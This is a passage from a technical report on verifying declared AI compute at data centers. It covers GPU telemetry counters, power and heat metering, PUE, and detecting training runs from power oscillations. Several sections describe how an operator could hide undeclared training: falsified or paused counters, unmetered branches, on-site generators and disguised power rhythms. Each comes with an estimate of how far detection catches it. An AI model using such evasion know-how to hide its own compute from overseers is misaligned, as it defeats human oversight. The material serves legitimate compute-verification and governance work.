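| Active compute units | Average share of the compute units that had work assigned | Telling a full chip from a nearly empty one |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor units were working | Estimating operations |
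| Memory traffic | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | Recognizing work limited by memory speed, such as writing replies |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Converting cycles into operations |
| Temperature | Degrees | A rough check on power |
| Power | Watts, either now or averaged over the last second | Telling idle chips from busy ones |
| Total energy | A running total in millijoules | Energy of a job, from one reading before and one after |

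The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) comes with the chip's driver and provides the basic readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings to recognize training. They read the counters once a second and found no measurable slowdown.

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds finer counters, including tensor activity and memory traffic. According to the *Profiling* documentation, DCGM gives one value per second by default and ten per second at most. Each value is an average that doesn't show which kernel caused the activity. On Ampere and older chips, DCGM can't read some of the counters at the same time.

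Starting with the H100 generation, NVML also offers many of the finer counters through an interface called GPM. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that these counters accumulate continuously, so they include short bursts of work between readings.

Kernel profilers such as Nsight Compute give the most detail because they measure kernels one by one. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A verifier can use a profiler when rerunning a sample of the declared work, but not to monitor a whole site.

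### Why 100 percent utilization can mean little arithmetic

GPU utilization is the most familiar counter and the easiest to misread. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference page defines it as the percentage of time when at least one kernel was running. A single kernel that occupied one of the H100's 132 compute units for the whole period would therefore give a reading of 100 percent.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained small models on six kinds of chip. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilization was 100 percent whether the chip processed one text at a time or 128. The chip achieved 1.2 percent of its peak arithmetic rate and drew 72 watts with one text, compared with 44 percent and 148 watts with 128. With one text, the NVIDIA chips showed 40 to 55 percent utilization but achieved less than 1 percent of their peak arithmetic rate.

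A verifier who multiplied the MI210's utilization by its peak rate would have overstated its operations 83-fold in the one-text runs. The utilization counter can still be used to count the hours in which a chip was active, which options A and C in Baker and colleagues' scheme require.

The counter for active compute units is more informative, but it also counts units that are only waiting for data. Power draw can also be a misleading measure of computation. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4 percent of its peak rate and 307 watts at 28 percent.

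### Estimating operations from tensor activity

Tensor activity is the best of these counters for estimating operations, but it has to be corrected for clock speed, because a slower chip completes fewer cycles per second. Pedersen and colleagues use this formula:

share of peak arithmetic rate ≈ tensor activity × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

During one long calculation on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, or 74 percent of the tensor units' maximum of 1,830. If a chip at the example site had tensor activity of 54 percent at that clock speed, it would be running at 40 percent of its peak rate, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ignoring the clock speed would make the estimate 35 percent too high.

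A verifier also needs to know the number format, because the same tensor activity means twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor counters for the two formats, so a verifier can check the format stated in the log on chips that support these counters.

Pedersen and colleagues tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications. It usually overestimated slightly because chips fill incomplete blocks with zeros. After a correction for this, at least 95 percent of the estimates for each chip and format were within 2 percentage points of the true rate. On the newer GB200, the estimates were still about 1 point too low on average. At the example site, 1 point of the peak rate over 30 days is 2.6 × 10^23 operations, enough for as many as 260 small experiments.

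Agreement was worse for the 608 real training jobs, where the counters and the training software differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The average difference was below 5 points for every group of jobs with 768 chips or more, but it was 12.2 points for jobs on 16 chips, about half of those jobs' average utilization of 24 percent. This is discouraging for anyone looking for small experiments, though some of the differences came from errors in the software's operation counts.

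Recomputation caused one such difference. For a job on 256 chips, the software calculated 26 percent utilization and the counters indicated 34 percent. Including the repeated forward pass raised the software's figure to 33 percent. The verifier should therefore compare the counters with the expected number of hardware operations, including recomputation and padding.

The other counters need similar care. Wassermann and colleagues compared GPM's figure for active compute units with Nsight Compute's and found an average difference of 28 points. Adjusting for idle time and changes in clock speed reduced the difference to 2.3 points.

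### How accurate the power readings are

In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), the standard early study, Yang, Adámek and Armour examined more than 70 NVIDIA chips and checked the power readings of those they had at hand against an external meter. The error was proportional to power, usually up to about 5 percent, rather than within the 5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation. For a chip drawing 700 watts, a 5 percent error is 35 watts.

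Some power readings also had gaps in time. The A100 measured its power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The H100's "instant" reading had the same gap, but its default reading averaged over a full second. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, the instant reading covered 20 of every 100 milliseconds and included the processor's power.

When the researchers ran nine common programs once each and used the readings without correction, the average error in measured energy was 39 percent. Repeating each program, varying the timing and discarding the start-up period reduced the error to 5 percent. The remaining error came mainly from small differences between the resistors that measure the current, so each chip's error persists however long the job runs.

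Later studies suggest that the readings are much better over long periods than short ones. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues trained 500 small models on an H100 in a server with a calibrated meter. The correlation between the chip's readings and the meter's was 0.99 for complete training runs but only 0.64 for single passes through the data, which lasted about 12 seconds on average. The command-line tool had returned too few readings, and querying NVML directly raised the correlation for single passes to 0.99. A high correlation doesn't prove that the readings are correct, since a sensor that always reads 5 percent low would correlate perfectly with the meter.

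*PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA chips update even their instant power reading only about ten times a second. In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), an averaged power reading took a few seconds to show a jump from idle to full power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) still assumes an error of 5 percent for NVML, citing NVIDIA. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell data-center chips, such as the B200, so a verifier should check a sample of them against its own meter.

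The total-energy counter is better for reconciliation than adding up power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses it because one-second averages blur short phases of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) notes that data-center chips have this counter but many workstation cards lack it. That paper's measuring software records the source of every energy figure and never treats a zero as a measurement, a rule worth copying. The counter probably depends on the same resistors, in which case the 5 percent error would remain.

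How much the chips' errors matter depends on whether they cancel. The example site's chips should use 3.5 GWh in the 30 days, excluding hosts and cooling. If every chip read 5 percent low, the total would be 0.18 GWh too low, enough to hide about 500 small experiments. If the errors were independent and typically 5 percent, the total would be off by only 0.05 percent, or about five experiments. Yang and colleagues saw no pattern by model or manufacturer, which suggests that errors cancel, but both chips in their energy tests read about 5 percent low. Checking a random sample of the site's chips would show whether their errors cancel.

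### Matching counters to the log

The verifier can match the counters to the log as follows:

1. Synchronize the clocks of the servers, the scheduler and the monitoring software.
2. Read tensor activity and clock speed at least every 30 seconds, the longest period over which the tensor counter can average. Read total energy at the start and end of every job. Store each reading with the chip's serial number and the time.
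3. Use the scheduler's log to assign every stretch of each chip's time to a job or to "no job". If several programs share a chip, separate them by process number, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) includes with each utilization sample for a process.
4. Calculate the operations and energy for each stretch and compare them with the figures expected from the log.
5. List every difference larger than the agreed measurement error, and every period without readings.

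The table shows an invented day on one of the example site's eight-chip servers. Power is per chip.

| Time | Log | Counters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–08:00 | Training at 40% of peak | 41% of peak, 610 W | Match |
| 08:00–12:00 | No job | 40% of peak, 600 W | Activity without a log entry |
| 12:00–18:00 | Training at 40% of peak | 0% of peak, 100 W | Log entry without activity |
| 18:00–24:00 | Training at 20% of peak | 40% of peak, 600 W | Activity of the wrong size |

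Over the whole day, the counters indicate only 7 percent more operations than the log, because the logged job that never ran offsets much of the unlogged work. A verifier who compared only daily totals might attribute the difference to measurement error.

The activity from 08:00 to 12:00 could be a hardware test or a hidden experiment. The job at 12:00 may have crashed or run on other chips, or the operator may have declared work that never took place. In the evening, the chips performed twice the expected operations. Full recomputation would explain an excess of only about a third, so the verifier should look for a wrong parameter count in the log or a second program on the same chips.

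Model servers are harder to match because they handle many requests at once, so the verifier can't assign the readings to individual calls. The verifier can still compare the number of tokens a server processed in an hour with its activity in that hour. While a model generates text, tensor activity is low, so memory traffic and energy are more informative.

Matching by chip makes small experiments much easier to find. An experiment of 700 chip-hours on a single server keeps eight supposedly idle chips at 600 watts for more than three days. It would be far less visible if its operations were spread over chips already busy with declared work. Its 10^21 operations would raise the whole site's average share of peak for the month by only 0.004 percentage points.

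### Protecting the readings

This comparison is only as reliable as the readings. The operator has the administrator rights needed to read DCGM's finer counters, and an administrator can also pause their collection for a whole server. NVIDIA recommends doing so while engineers use a kernel profiler. During a pause, DCGM returns blank values, which the verifier should treat as unexplained until the operator shows what ran. False values are more dangerous than blanks because they leave no gap in the record.

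Rahman and Tajdari set out what monitoring would need if the operator might falsify the readings:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get the values from the chip through firmware that the operator can't alter.
- **Signed readings.** The chip must sign its readings with a built-in key. Each signature must also cover a fresh number, so that the operator can't present old readings as new.
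- **Secure boot.** The machine must verify that it is running the approved monitoring software.

As of 2026, ordinary data-center chips have the counters, but standard NVML and DCGM readings have no signature that would let an outsider recognize a forged or repeated value. Rahman and Tajdari leave the necessary hardware for others to develop. Even signed readings would be wrong if the sensor was inaccurate or someone had tampered with it.

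*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes on-chip circuits that check whether kernels behave as expected, with an average slowdown of 4.6 percent. The design is meant to stop attackers who run malicious kernels, and it assumes the counters are trustworthy, so it wouldn't protect a verifier against the machine's owner. The paper also notes that data centers often disable access to detailed counters because the values can reveal information about other users' work. An operator could therefore have a good reason to limit the counter data it shares.

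Until chips can sign their readings, the verifier can check them against a meter it owns. The energy use reported by the chips in a rack, plus that of the rack's other equipment, should equal the meter's reading. The other equipment limits the precision of this check because its power draw varies. In the four-chip server that Kocher and colleagues used, components without built-in sensors drew 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts in a stress test. That 158-watt difference is more than one chip at the example site draws when idle.

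A matching energy total also doesn't confirm the tensor readings, because a chip can draw considerable power while doing little arithmetic. To check those readings, the verifier could run DCGM's load generator, which produces a known amount of tensor work, on randomly chosen chips at unannounced times. This would show whether the counters respond correctly, at least during the test.

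## Measuring power and heat at the rack and the building

A meter owned by the verifier does not depend on the operator's software, but it always measures more than the chips' power use. Meters far from the chips are few and easy to seal, but they also measure cooling, lighting and wiring losses.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a data center at high voltage and passes through several conversions. In the layout that *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes, a transformer lowers the voltage from 35,000 volts to 415 or 480. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries supply power during short grid failures. Panels or distribution units divide it among the racks, where power supplies convert it to about 50 volts of direct current. A final converter next to the chip lowers the voltage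 to about 1 volt.

Every stage of power delivery turns some of the electricity into heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2 to 3 percent in distribution, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack's power supplies and 8 to 12 percent in the final converters. At the midpoints of these ranges, about 81 of every 100 kilowatt-hours reach the chips. Only the distribution and UPS losses occur before a rack meter, so a verifier comparing building and rack readings should count just those two.

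| Meter location | What it covers | Usual accuracy | Usual interval | Can the verifier own and seal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything that runs on grid power, including cooling and offices | Within 1% | 15 or 30 minutes | Yes, with one or a few meters |
| UPS output | Racks, wiring after the UPS, sometimes cooling fans | Within a few percent for the built-in display | Often read by hand | Yes, by adding a separate meter |
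| Panel feeding a group of racks | Chips, host processors, switches, fans and rack power supplies | 0.2 to 0.5% for a good separate meter | Seconds to a minute | Yes, with dozens of meters |
| Rack power supply | One rack | Can read consistently high | A few seconds | Hard, because the sensor is part of the operator's equipment |
| Chip | Chip and its memory | About 5% | Up to ten times a second | Only by changing the server's design |

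Most of the accuracy figures come from the Better Buildings Solution Center's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017). The interval for the grid connection is the one GSA, the agency that manages US government buildings, gives for advanced building meters. Meter accuracy classes are named after the permitted error, so a class 0.5 meter should stay within 0.5 percent over its rated range. Large circuits also need current transformers, which scale down the current for the meter and add their own error.

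Panels are probably the best place to compare the logs with measured power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site where each panel can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts. The example site's racks draw 7 megawatts on average, so it would need at least 36 such panels. Sealing a few dozen meters is practical, but metering 10,000 chips individually would require extra parts between each chip and its power supply, according to Baker and colleagues.

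Meta's engineers also found that the sensors in the racks' own power supplies consistently read too high, compared with both an oscilloscope and the panel sensors. They attribute this partly to caution, since a sensor that reads low could let a rack overload its circuit. Taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum brought the figures close to those from the panel sensors. This correction suits Meta's equipment, but a verifier would have to repeat the comparison elsewhere.

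Electricians usually have to switch off a circuit to install a meter, though many data centers have two supplies and can keep running on one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, suggest clamping a meter around an input cable, which suits existing buildings. The verifier should compare each installed meter's final readout with a portable meter on the same circuit, which exposes most errors in wiring, setup and data transfer. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident housings and inspections for hidden cables. They would also let the operator open a random sample of the meters to check that the meters only take measurements, and would have inspectors read the data on site. The Better Buildings guide calls wiring diagrams "notorious for being inaccurate", so they are not enough to find every cable.

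### What a meter error means in chip-hours

The example site's racks draw 7 megawatts and use 5.0 GWh in 30 days. The whole building uses 1.2 times as much (8.4 megawatts, or 6.0 GWh), which matches the energy the verifier calculated from the logs.

A chip that trains at 600 watts instead of idling at 100 adds 0.5 kilowatt-hours to the rack reading every hour. At the same ratio of 1.2, it adds 0.6 kilowatt-hours to the building reading. Dividing each meter's error in kilowatt-hours by the figure for that meter gives the number of chip-hours of training that the error could hide.

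| Meter error | At the racks | At the building | Hidden work on otherwise idle chips | Experiments of 700 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 MWh | 30 MWh | 50,000 chip-hours | about 70 |
| 2% | 101 MWh | 121 MWh | 200,000 chip-hours | about 290 |

The first row is equivalent to 70 chips working all month and the second to 280. An undeclared chip in a metered rack is easier to notice, because it also adds its idle power and its share of the server's power. It adds about 0.8 kilowatts at the rack, so an error of 0.5 percent could hide only 44 such chips.

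Independent errors partly cancel across 36 panel meters, as they do across the chips' own sensors. If the meters measure similar loads, an error of 0.5 percent in each becomes about 0.08 percent in the total, or 8,400 chip-hours. Meters from one factory batch may all err in the same direction, so the verifier should have an independent laboratory calibrate a sample of them.

### Power usage effectiveness

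The ratio of 1.2 is the site's PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole data center ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

PUE depends on where the computing equipment is considered to begin. The current standard, ISO/IEC (2026), has three categories of measurement, from basic to advanced. The Better Buildings guide describes a similar scheme, in which the basic level measures at the UPS output and so counts losses between the UPS and the racks as computing. If the example site loses 0.07 megawatts there, its PUE is 1.19 by this method. Multiplying the rack reading by 1.19 would make the expected building total about 60 MWh too low, and an honest operator would appear to have run 100,000 extra chip-hours.

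The ratio also changes over time because cooling needs more power in hot weather. At Meta's site, the ratio rose in summer and for short intervals exceeded the planners' estimate. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities and found that the best current systems could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08. These systems supply water warm enough for outside air or evaporation to cool it nearly all year. A site that rarely needs refrigeration should have a steadier PUE, which would help the verifier.

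PUE varies with load because part of the overhead is fixed. A transformer, for instance, has a core loss even when it supplies very little power, and the model in *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) includes this loss. Suppose 0.6 of the example site's 1.4 megawatts of overhead is fixed and the rest is proportional to the load. If the racks drew only 3.5 megawatts, the overhead would be 1.0 megawatt and the PUE 1.29. Equipment specifications are not enough to determine the overhead at a given load. *M&V Guidelines* (Traber, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers typically quote efficiency for one standard operating condition, which often differs from long-term use.

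A lower PUE does not always mean lower energy use. Fans inside servers count as computing equipment, so removing them saves energy but raises the PUE if nothing else changes. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a data center in Florida, where 53 percent of the energy saved by one liquid-cooling design came from removing these fans. Zhang and colleagues also found that warmer cooling water can lower the PUE while raising the servers' power use.

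The verifier should therefore meter the overhead instead of assuming a yearly average. If the true ratio in a cool month were 1.15 and the verifier allowed 1.2, the 0.25 GWh difference could power more than 400,000 unlogged chip-hours. Kimpson and colleagues warn against subtracting a fixed overhead even for a single machine, because the operator controls its fans, clocks and idle states. The idle power of the A100 they tested ranged from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

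### Adding up the levels

With meters at several levels, the verifier can check them against each other:

building feed = racks + losses in between + cooling + other metered loads + difference

The figures for the example site are again invented.

| Item | Average power | Energy in 30 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 7.00 MW | 5.04 GWh | Panel meters |
| Transformers and switchgear | 0.21 MW | 0.15 GWh | Calculated from tests |
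| UPS | 0.22 MW | 0.16 GWh | Calculated from tests |
| Cables and panels | 0.07 MW | 0.05 GWh | Calculated from tests |
| Cooling | 0.82 MW | 0.59 GWh | Separate meter |
| Lighting and offices | 0.08 MW | 0.06 GWh | Separate meter |
| **Sum** | **8.40 MW** | **6.05 GWh** | Should equal the building meter |

Suppose that 500 undeclared chips run on a branch with no panel meter. The chips and their servers draw 0.4 megawatts, or 0.29 GWh over the month, which the building meter records but the rack meters do not. The cooling meter records the extra cooling. The building feed therefore exceeds the sum of the other meters by at least 0.29 GWh, and the verifier can look for the branch by moving portable meters from one switchboard to the next.

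Whether the difference stands out depends on how accurate the meters are. If every meter errs by 0.5 percent in the least favorable direction and the calculated losses are off by a tenth, a site with no unmetered use could still show a difference of about 0.09 GWh. With meter errors of 2 percent, it could show 0.27 GWh, barely less than the 500 chips use. An unmetered branch with 50 chips would use only 0.03 GWh and go unnoticed with either set of meters. A bias in one direction is particularly harmful. Meta's power supplies tend to read high, and if the verifier relied on rack sensors that read 2 percent high, the difference would understate unmetered use by 0.10 GWh.

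Comparing the rack readings with the building reading tests the meters and the wiring, not the logs. Unlogged work on a metered rack raises both readings together, so it creates no discrepancy between them. To find that work, the verifier has to compare the rack total with the energy expected from the logs.

If the building meter's month starts 15 minutes before the racks', the totals will also differ, by 2.1 MWh or 3,500 chip-hours. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes a system that covers a whole research data center with synchronized timestamps and checks that no readings are lost. When language models ran there, chip counters alone understated the true energy use by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

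Full metering is ambitious but has precedents. LBNL, a US national laboratory in Berkeley, planned to use hundreds of meters to track a building with an initial 7 megawatts of computing equipment, the same load as the example site's racks. The building's expected PUE was about 1.06, which would leave much less overhead to account for.

### Heat as a second measurement

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat. In a liquid-cooled site, the verifier can measure the heat that the coolant carries away:

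heat per second = coolant mass per second × temperature rise × heat capacity

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.18 kilojoules. If water carried away all 7 megawatts of heat from the example site's racks and warmed by 10 °C, about 167 kilograms would have to flow through every second.

In practice, some heat escapes into the air. Liquid cooling attached directly to the chips may capture only a little over 70 percent of a rack's heat, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*. Even in a supercomputer where water cooled every component, *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) found that the heat in the water equaled only about 90 percent of the electricity used. At the example site, a 10 percent gap would be 0.7 megawatts, enough to run 875 busy chips and their servers. The gap at the supercomputer didn't grow when the water was warmer, so a verifier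 may be able to measure it once and correct for it. The verifier would have to recheck the correction after any change to the cooling.

Flow meters are less accurate than good electricity meters. The Better Buildings guide gives an error of 0.3 to 2 percent for turbine meters and 1 to 5 percent for ultrasonic ones, which clamp onto the outside of a pipe. Temperature errors also affect the result, because the heat is calculated from a small difference between two temperature readings. An error of 0.1 °C in a rise of 10 °C puts the heat off by 1 percent. Combined with a flow error of 2 percent, this typically gives a total error of about 2.2 percent, or 225,000 chip-hours at the example site.

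Heat measurements also arrive late. If the cooling loop holds 50,000 liters, water takes five minutes to go around it at the flow calculated above. Short bursts of work blur together in the readings, but a delay of minutes barely affects a monthly total. A tank that stores cold water can shift the cooling by hours, so the heat meter should be between the racks and the tank.

Despite these errors, heat is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the wiring. A rack powered by a hidden cable or a private generator still warms the coolant. Heat meters also help where a data center buys chilled water from another plant, whose electricity use doesn't appear on the building meter. An amendment to the older PUE standard, ISO/IEC (2018), requires heat meters there and converts the heat into electricity using a factor from the supplier, or 0.4 if there is none. For 7 megawatts of heat, the default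 factor gives 2.8 megawatts of electricity, more than three times what the example site's own cooling uses, so the verifier should insist on a measured factor.

Thermal images taken from aircraft or satellites provide a rougher check. They can show that a supposedly empty building is warm, or that cooling equipment is running at a site declared idle, but they can't provide a precise energy total. A satellite records only the moment it passes over, and cooling towers release much of their heat by evaporating water, which surface temperature reflects poorly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes power monitoring and overhead images as complementary, since a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. But even a facility with 10,000 H100-class chips, drawing about 10 megawatts, is hard to distinguish from the hundreds of other data centers of that size.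 A facility with 100 chips has no power signature that outsiders could distinguish.

### Batteries and generators

The grid meter does not measure electricity generated on site. Mughees and colleagues report that a power line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 led data centers to move about 1.5 gigawatts of demand to backup systems behind their meters. A similar fault in 2026 moved about 3.8 gigawatts. The grid meters would have shown demand collapsing while the backup systems carried the load. If the example site ran on generators for one hour, its grid meter would miss 8.4 MWh, which could offset the energy used by 14,000 chip-hours of hidden work.

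Batteries often have an honest purpose too. Training can make a facility's power drop to 20 or 25 percent of its full load within seconds and recover just as fast, and storage can spare the grid these swings. The verifier needs a balance that includes every source:

energy used on site = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports

Suppose the example site has an 8 MWh battery, enough to run it for almost an hour. If the battery starts the month full and ends it empty, the grid reading understates the month's consumption by at most 8 MWh. The battery's losses matter more. If it charges and discharges fully every day and loses 10 percent each time, it consumes 24 MWh in 30 days. That energy passes through the grid meter but never reaches a rack, so it looks like consumption on an unmetered branch until the verifier installs a meter that records flow in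 and out of the battery.

Generators need a meter at their output. The 2018 amendment also places the meter there for plants that produce heat and power together, and the 2026 edition requires on-site generation to be measured in kilowatt-hours. Routine tests of backup generators account for less than 0.5 percent of a site's energy in the Better Buildings guide. A permanent power plant, however, could supply a whole data center without the grid operator seeing the load. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors already produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 H100 chips.

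Panel meters avoid most of these complications because they are on the rack side of the UPS, the batteries and the generators, and measure the power the racks receive from any source. The exception is batteries inside the racks, which hardly affect a monthly total but can smooth out the rapid changes in power that help distinguish training from other work.

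## Telling training from inference by power and heat

Totals can match even when the log misstates the kind of work done. Suppose the example site's operator leaves the training job out of the log and claims instead that the agents processed another 7.5 × 10^12 tokens. At 4 × 10^11 operations per token, those tokens would account for the training job's 3 × 10^24 operations. If they were all prompt text, they would also account for its 1.04 GWh. The declared operations and energy would agree with the measurements, although 3,000 chips had spent the month training an undeclared model.

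Telling training from inference matters when a rule treats them differently. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, the running of a finished model. The distinction also matters when AI agents do research, because their own model calls are inference but many of the experiments they start are training. Training on chips that the log assigns to model calls may therefore be an unlogged experiment.

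### The rhythm of a training run

A large training job repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the data, drawing close to its maximum power. All the chips then exchange their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update. Their arithmetic units do little during the exchange, and none can start the next iteration until the slowest chip has finished. The power draw of thousands of chips therefore rises and falls together.

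*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from a large production job on H100 chips. The chips drew nearly their maximum power while computing and little more than idle power while communicating. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) gives a typical frequency of about 1 hertz, with computation filling 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. Power drops for longer when the job pauses to save a copy of the model, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 hertz, within the computing phase.

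Suppose each of the example site's 3,000 training chips draws 720 watts for 0.7 seconds and then 320 watts for 0.3 seconds. The average is still 600 watts per chip, but the racks' total draw rises and falls by 1.2 megawatts every second, about a sixth of its 7-megawatt average.

Inference power depends on when requests arrive. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models it as switching between processing prompts at high power, generating replies at lower power, and waiting. On a busy server, requests start and end at different times, so these changes overlap and become harder to distinguish. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create the repeated facility-wide fluctuations that training does.

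But inference can also produce a regular power pattern. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded each chip's power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of a finished model) and 405 inference runs. When they kept a fixed number of inference requests in progress, the requests tended to start and finish together, so power rose and fell in cycles about as long as one reply took. Power stayed above idle during these cycles, whereas in fine-tuning it fell to a low plateau each time a copy of the model was saved. A verifier therefore can't treat every repeating power pattern as training.

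The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is no better as a test. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and for 35 percent of them the ratio fell within the range of training. They concluded that a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

### How fast and where to measure

In the example above, a training chip averages 600 watts over any full second, so a meter that averages over one second would show a constant 600 watts. Readings that are too far apart also miss the oscillation, because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to follow it.

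Kimpson and colleagues tested these limits in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated power readings and a detection method described below. With two or more readings a second, they detected nearly all training runs. With one reading a second they detected 33 percent, and with one every two seconds the method did no better than chance. At 20 readings a second, they detected 94 percent of runs when they averaged each reading over half a second, but only 32 percent when they averaged it over a full second. They therefore recommend at least two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

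Two readings a second are enough only because a rhythm faster than 1 hertz appears in the readings as a slower one, which the method can still follow. This effect is called aliasing. Many meters filter it out, and those meters would need to take about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

Most meters that suit a monthly energy total are too slow for telling training from inference. At the example site, the verifier would have to specify faster meters for the 36 panels, but the same readings could serve both purposes.

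The meter's position also matters, because data centers install equipment to smooth the large power swings that power companies dislike. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads changes of a few milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. NVIDIA offers limits on how quickly a chip's power can change, as well as a minimum power level. An honest operator may use either. Kimpson and colleagues recommend placing a meter between the chips and any energy storage, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too. Moving the meter doesn't help when the chips do the smoothing themselves. In the simulations, however, the method still found every run whose communication phase drew more power than usual, so a minimum power level may weaken the rhythm without hiding it.

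Slower readings can be useful when one run spans several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, used the one-second readings that grid operators already collect. They calculated what share of the variation at all sites follows a single common pattern. For N sites with the same correlation r between every pair, the share is

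synchronization = (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N

Three unrelated sites score 0.33, and three sites with a correlation of 0.8 score 0.87. The calculation also identifies which sites take part. Chaudhary and colleagues designed it to protect the grid and tested it on a grid simulator with three data centers. It could also help a verifier detect a large run that a developer has divided among several smaller sites.

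### Following a rhythm that drifts

A search for a peak at one fixed frequency works poorly on real training, because the length of an iteration changes. A hot chip or a congested network link can slow the whole job for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch wanders:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
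2. For every frame, calculate how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Divide each strength by the median strength in that frame and take the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is high where one frequency stands out.
4. Choose one frequency per frame so that the total contrast is as high as possible, subtracting one point for every step to a neighboring frequency.
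5. Divide the total by the number of frames, and report training if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1 percent of five-minute periods without a large training run exceed.

The deduction in step 4 is small when the path follows a slow drift and large when it jumps between random peaks. If a training run has a contrast of 2 in each of 36 frames and its frequency moves ten steps in total, its score is (72 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. In one of the published examples, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

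In the simulations, one large job took 90 percent of the computing load's peak power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The task was to tell whether the large job was training or inference. The method detected every training run with little or moderate drift and 96 percent of those with the most drift. A fixed-frequency search detected 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of those that drifted by 0.4 hertz.

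A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still too high for continuous use. Each meter produces a result every five minutes, or 288 a day, so meters on 36 panels would produce about 100 false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results over time. They compared each score with 5,000 scores from simulated periods without a large training run and calculated p, the share that were at least as high. They then multiplied a running total by 1 ÷ (2 × √p) and raised an alarm when the total passed 1,000. A score in the top 1 percent multiplies the total by at least 5, so five in a row are enough. An average score multiplies it by 0.7, which offsets occasional high scores that occur by chance. The method produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. If the example site's verifier restarted the test at every panel each day, it could expect one or two false alarms a month.

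Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways in which an operator might disguise the rhythm. The method detected at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of 46 variations. The most effective disguise hid 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. That disguise didn't slow the chips, but it made training less effective. In an experiment with a small language model, the disguised run needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after the researchers adjusted its settings. A run using a different form of the disguise needed 267 percent more, and the combined test caught every such run within six hours.

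A 93 percent penalty would add 1.9 million chip-hours to the example site's training job at 40 percent utilization. Only 1.4 million were left over when the model calls ran at 30 percent of peak, so the disguised job wouldn't fit. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, and the penalty could be different for a large one.

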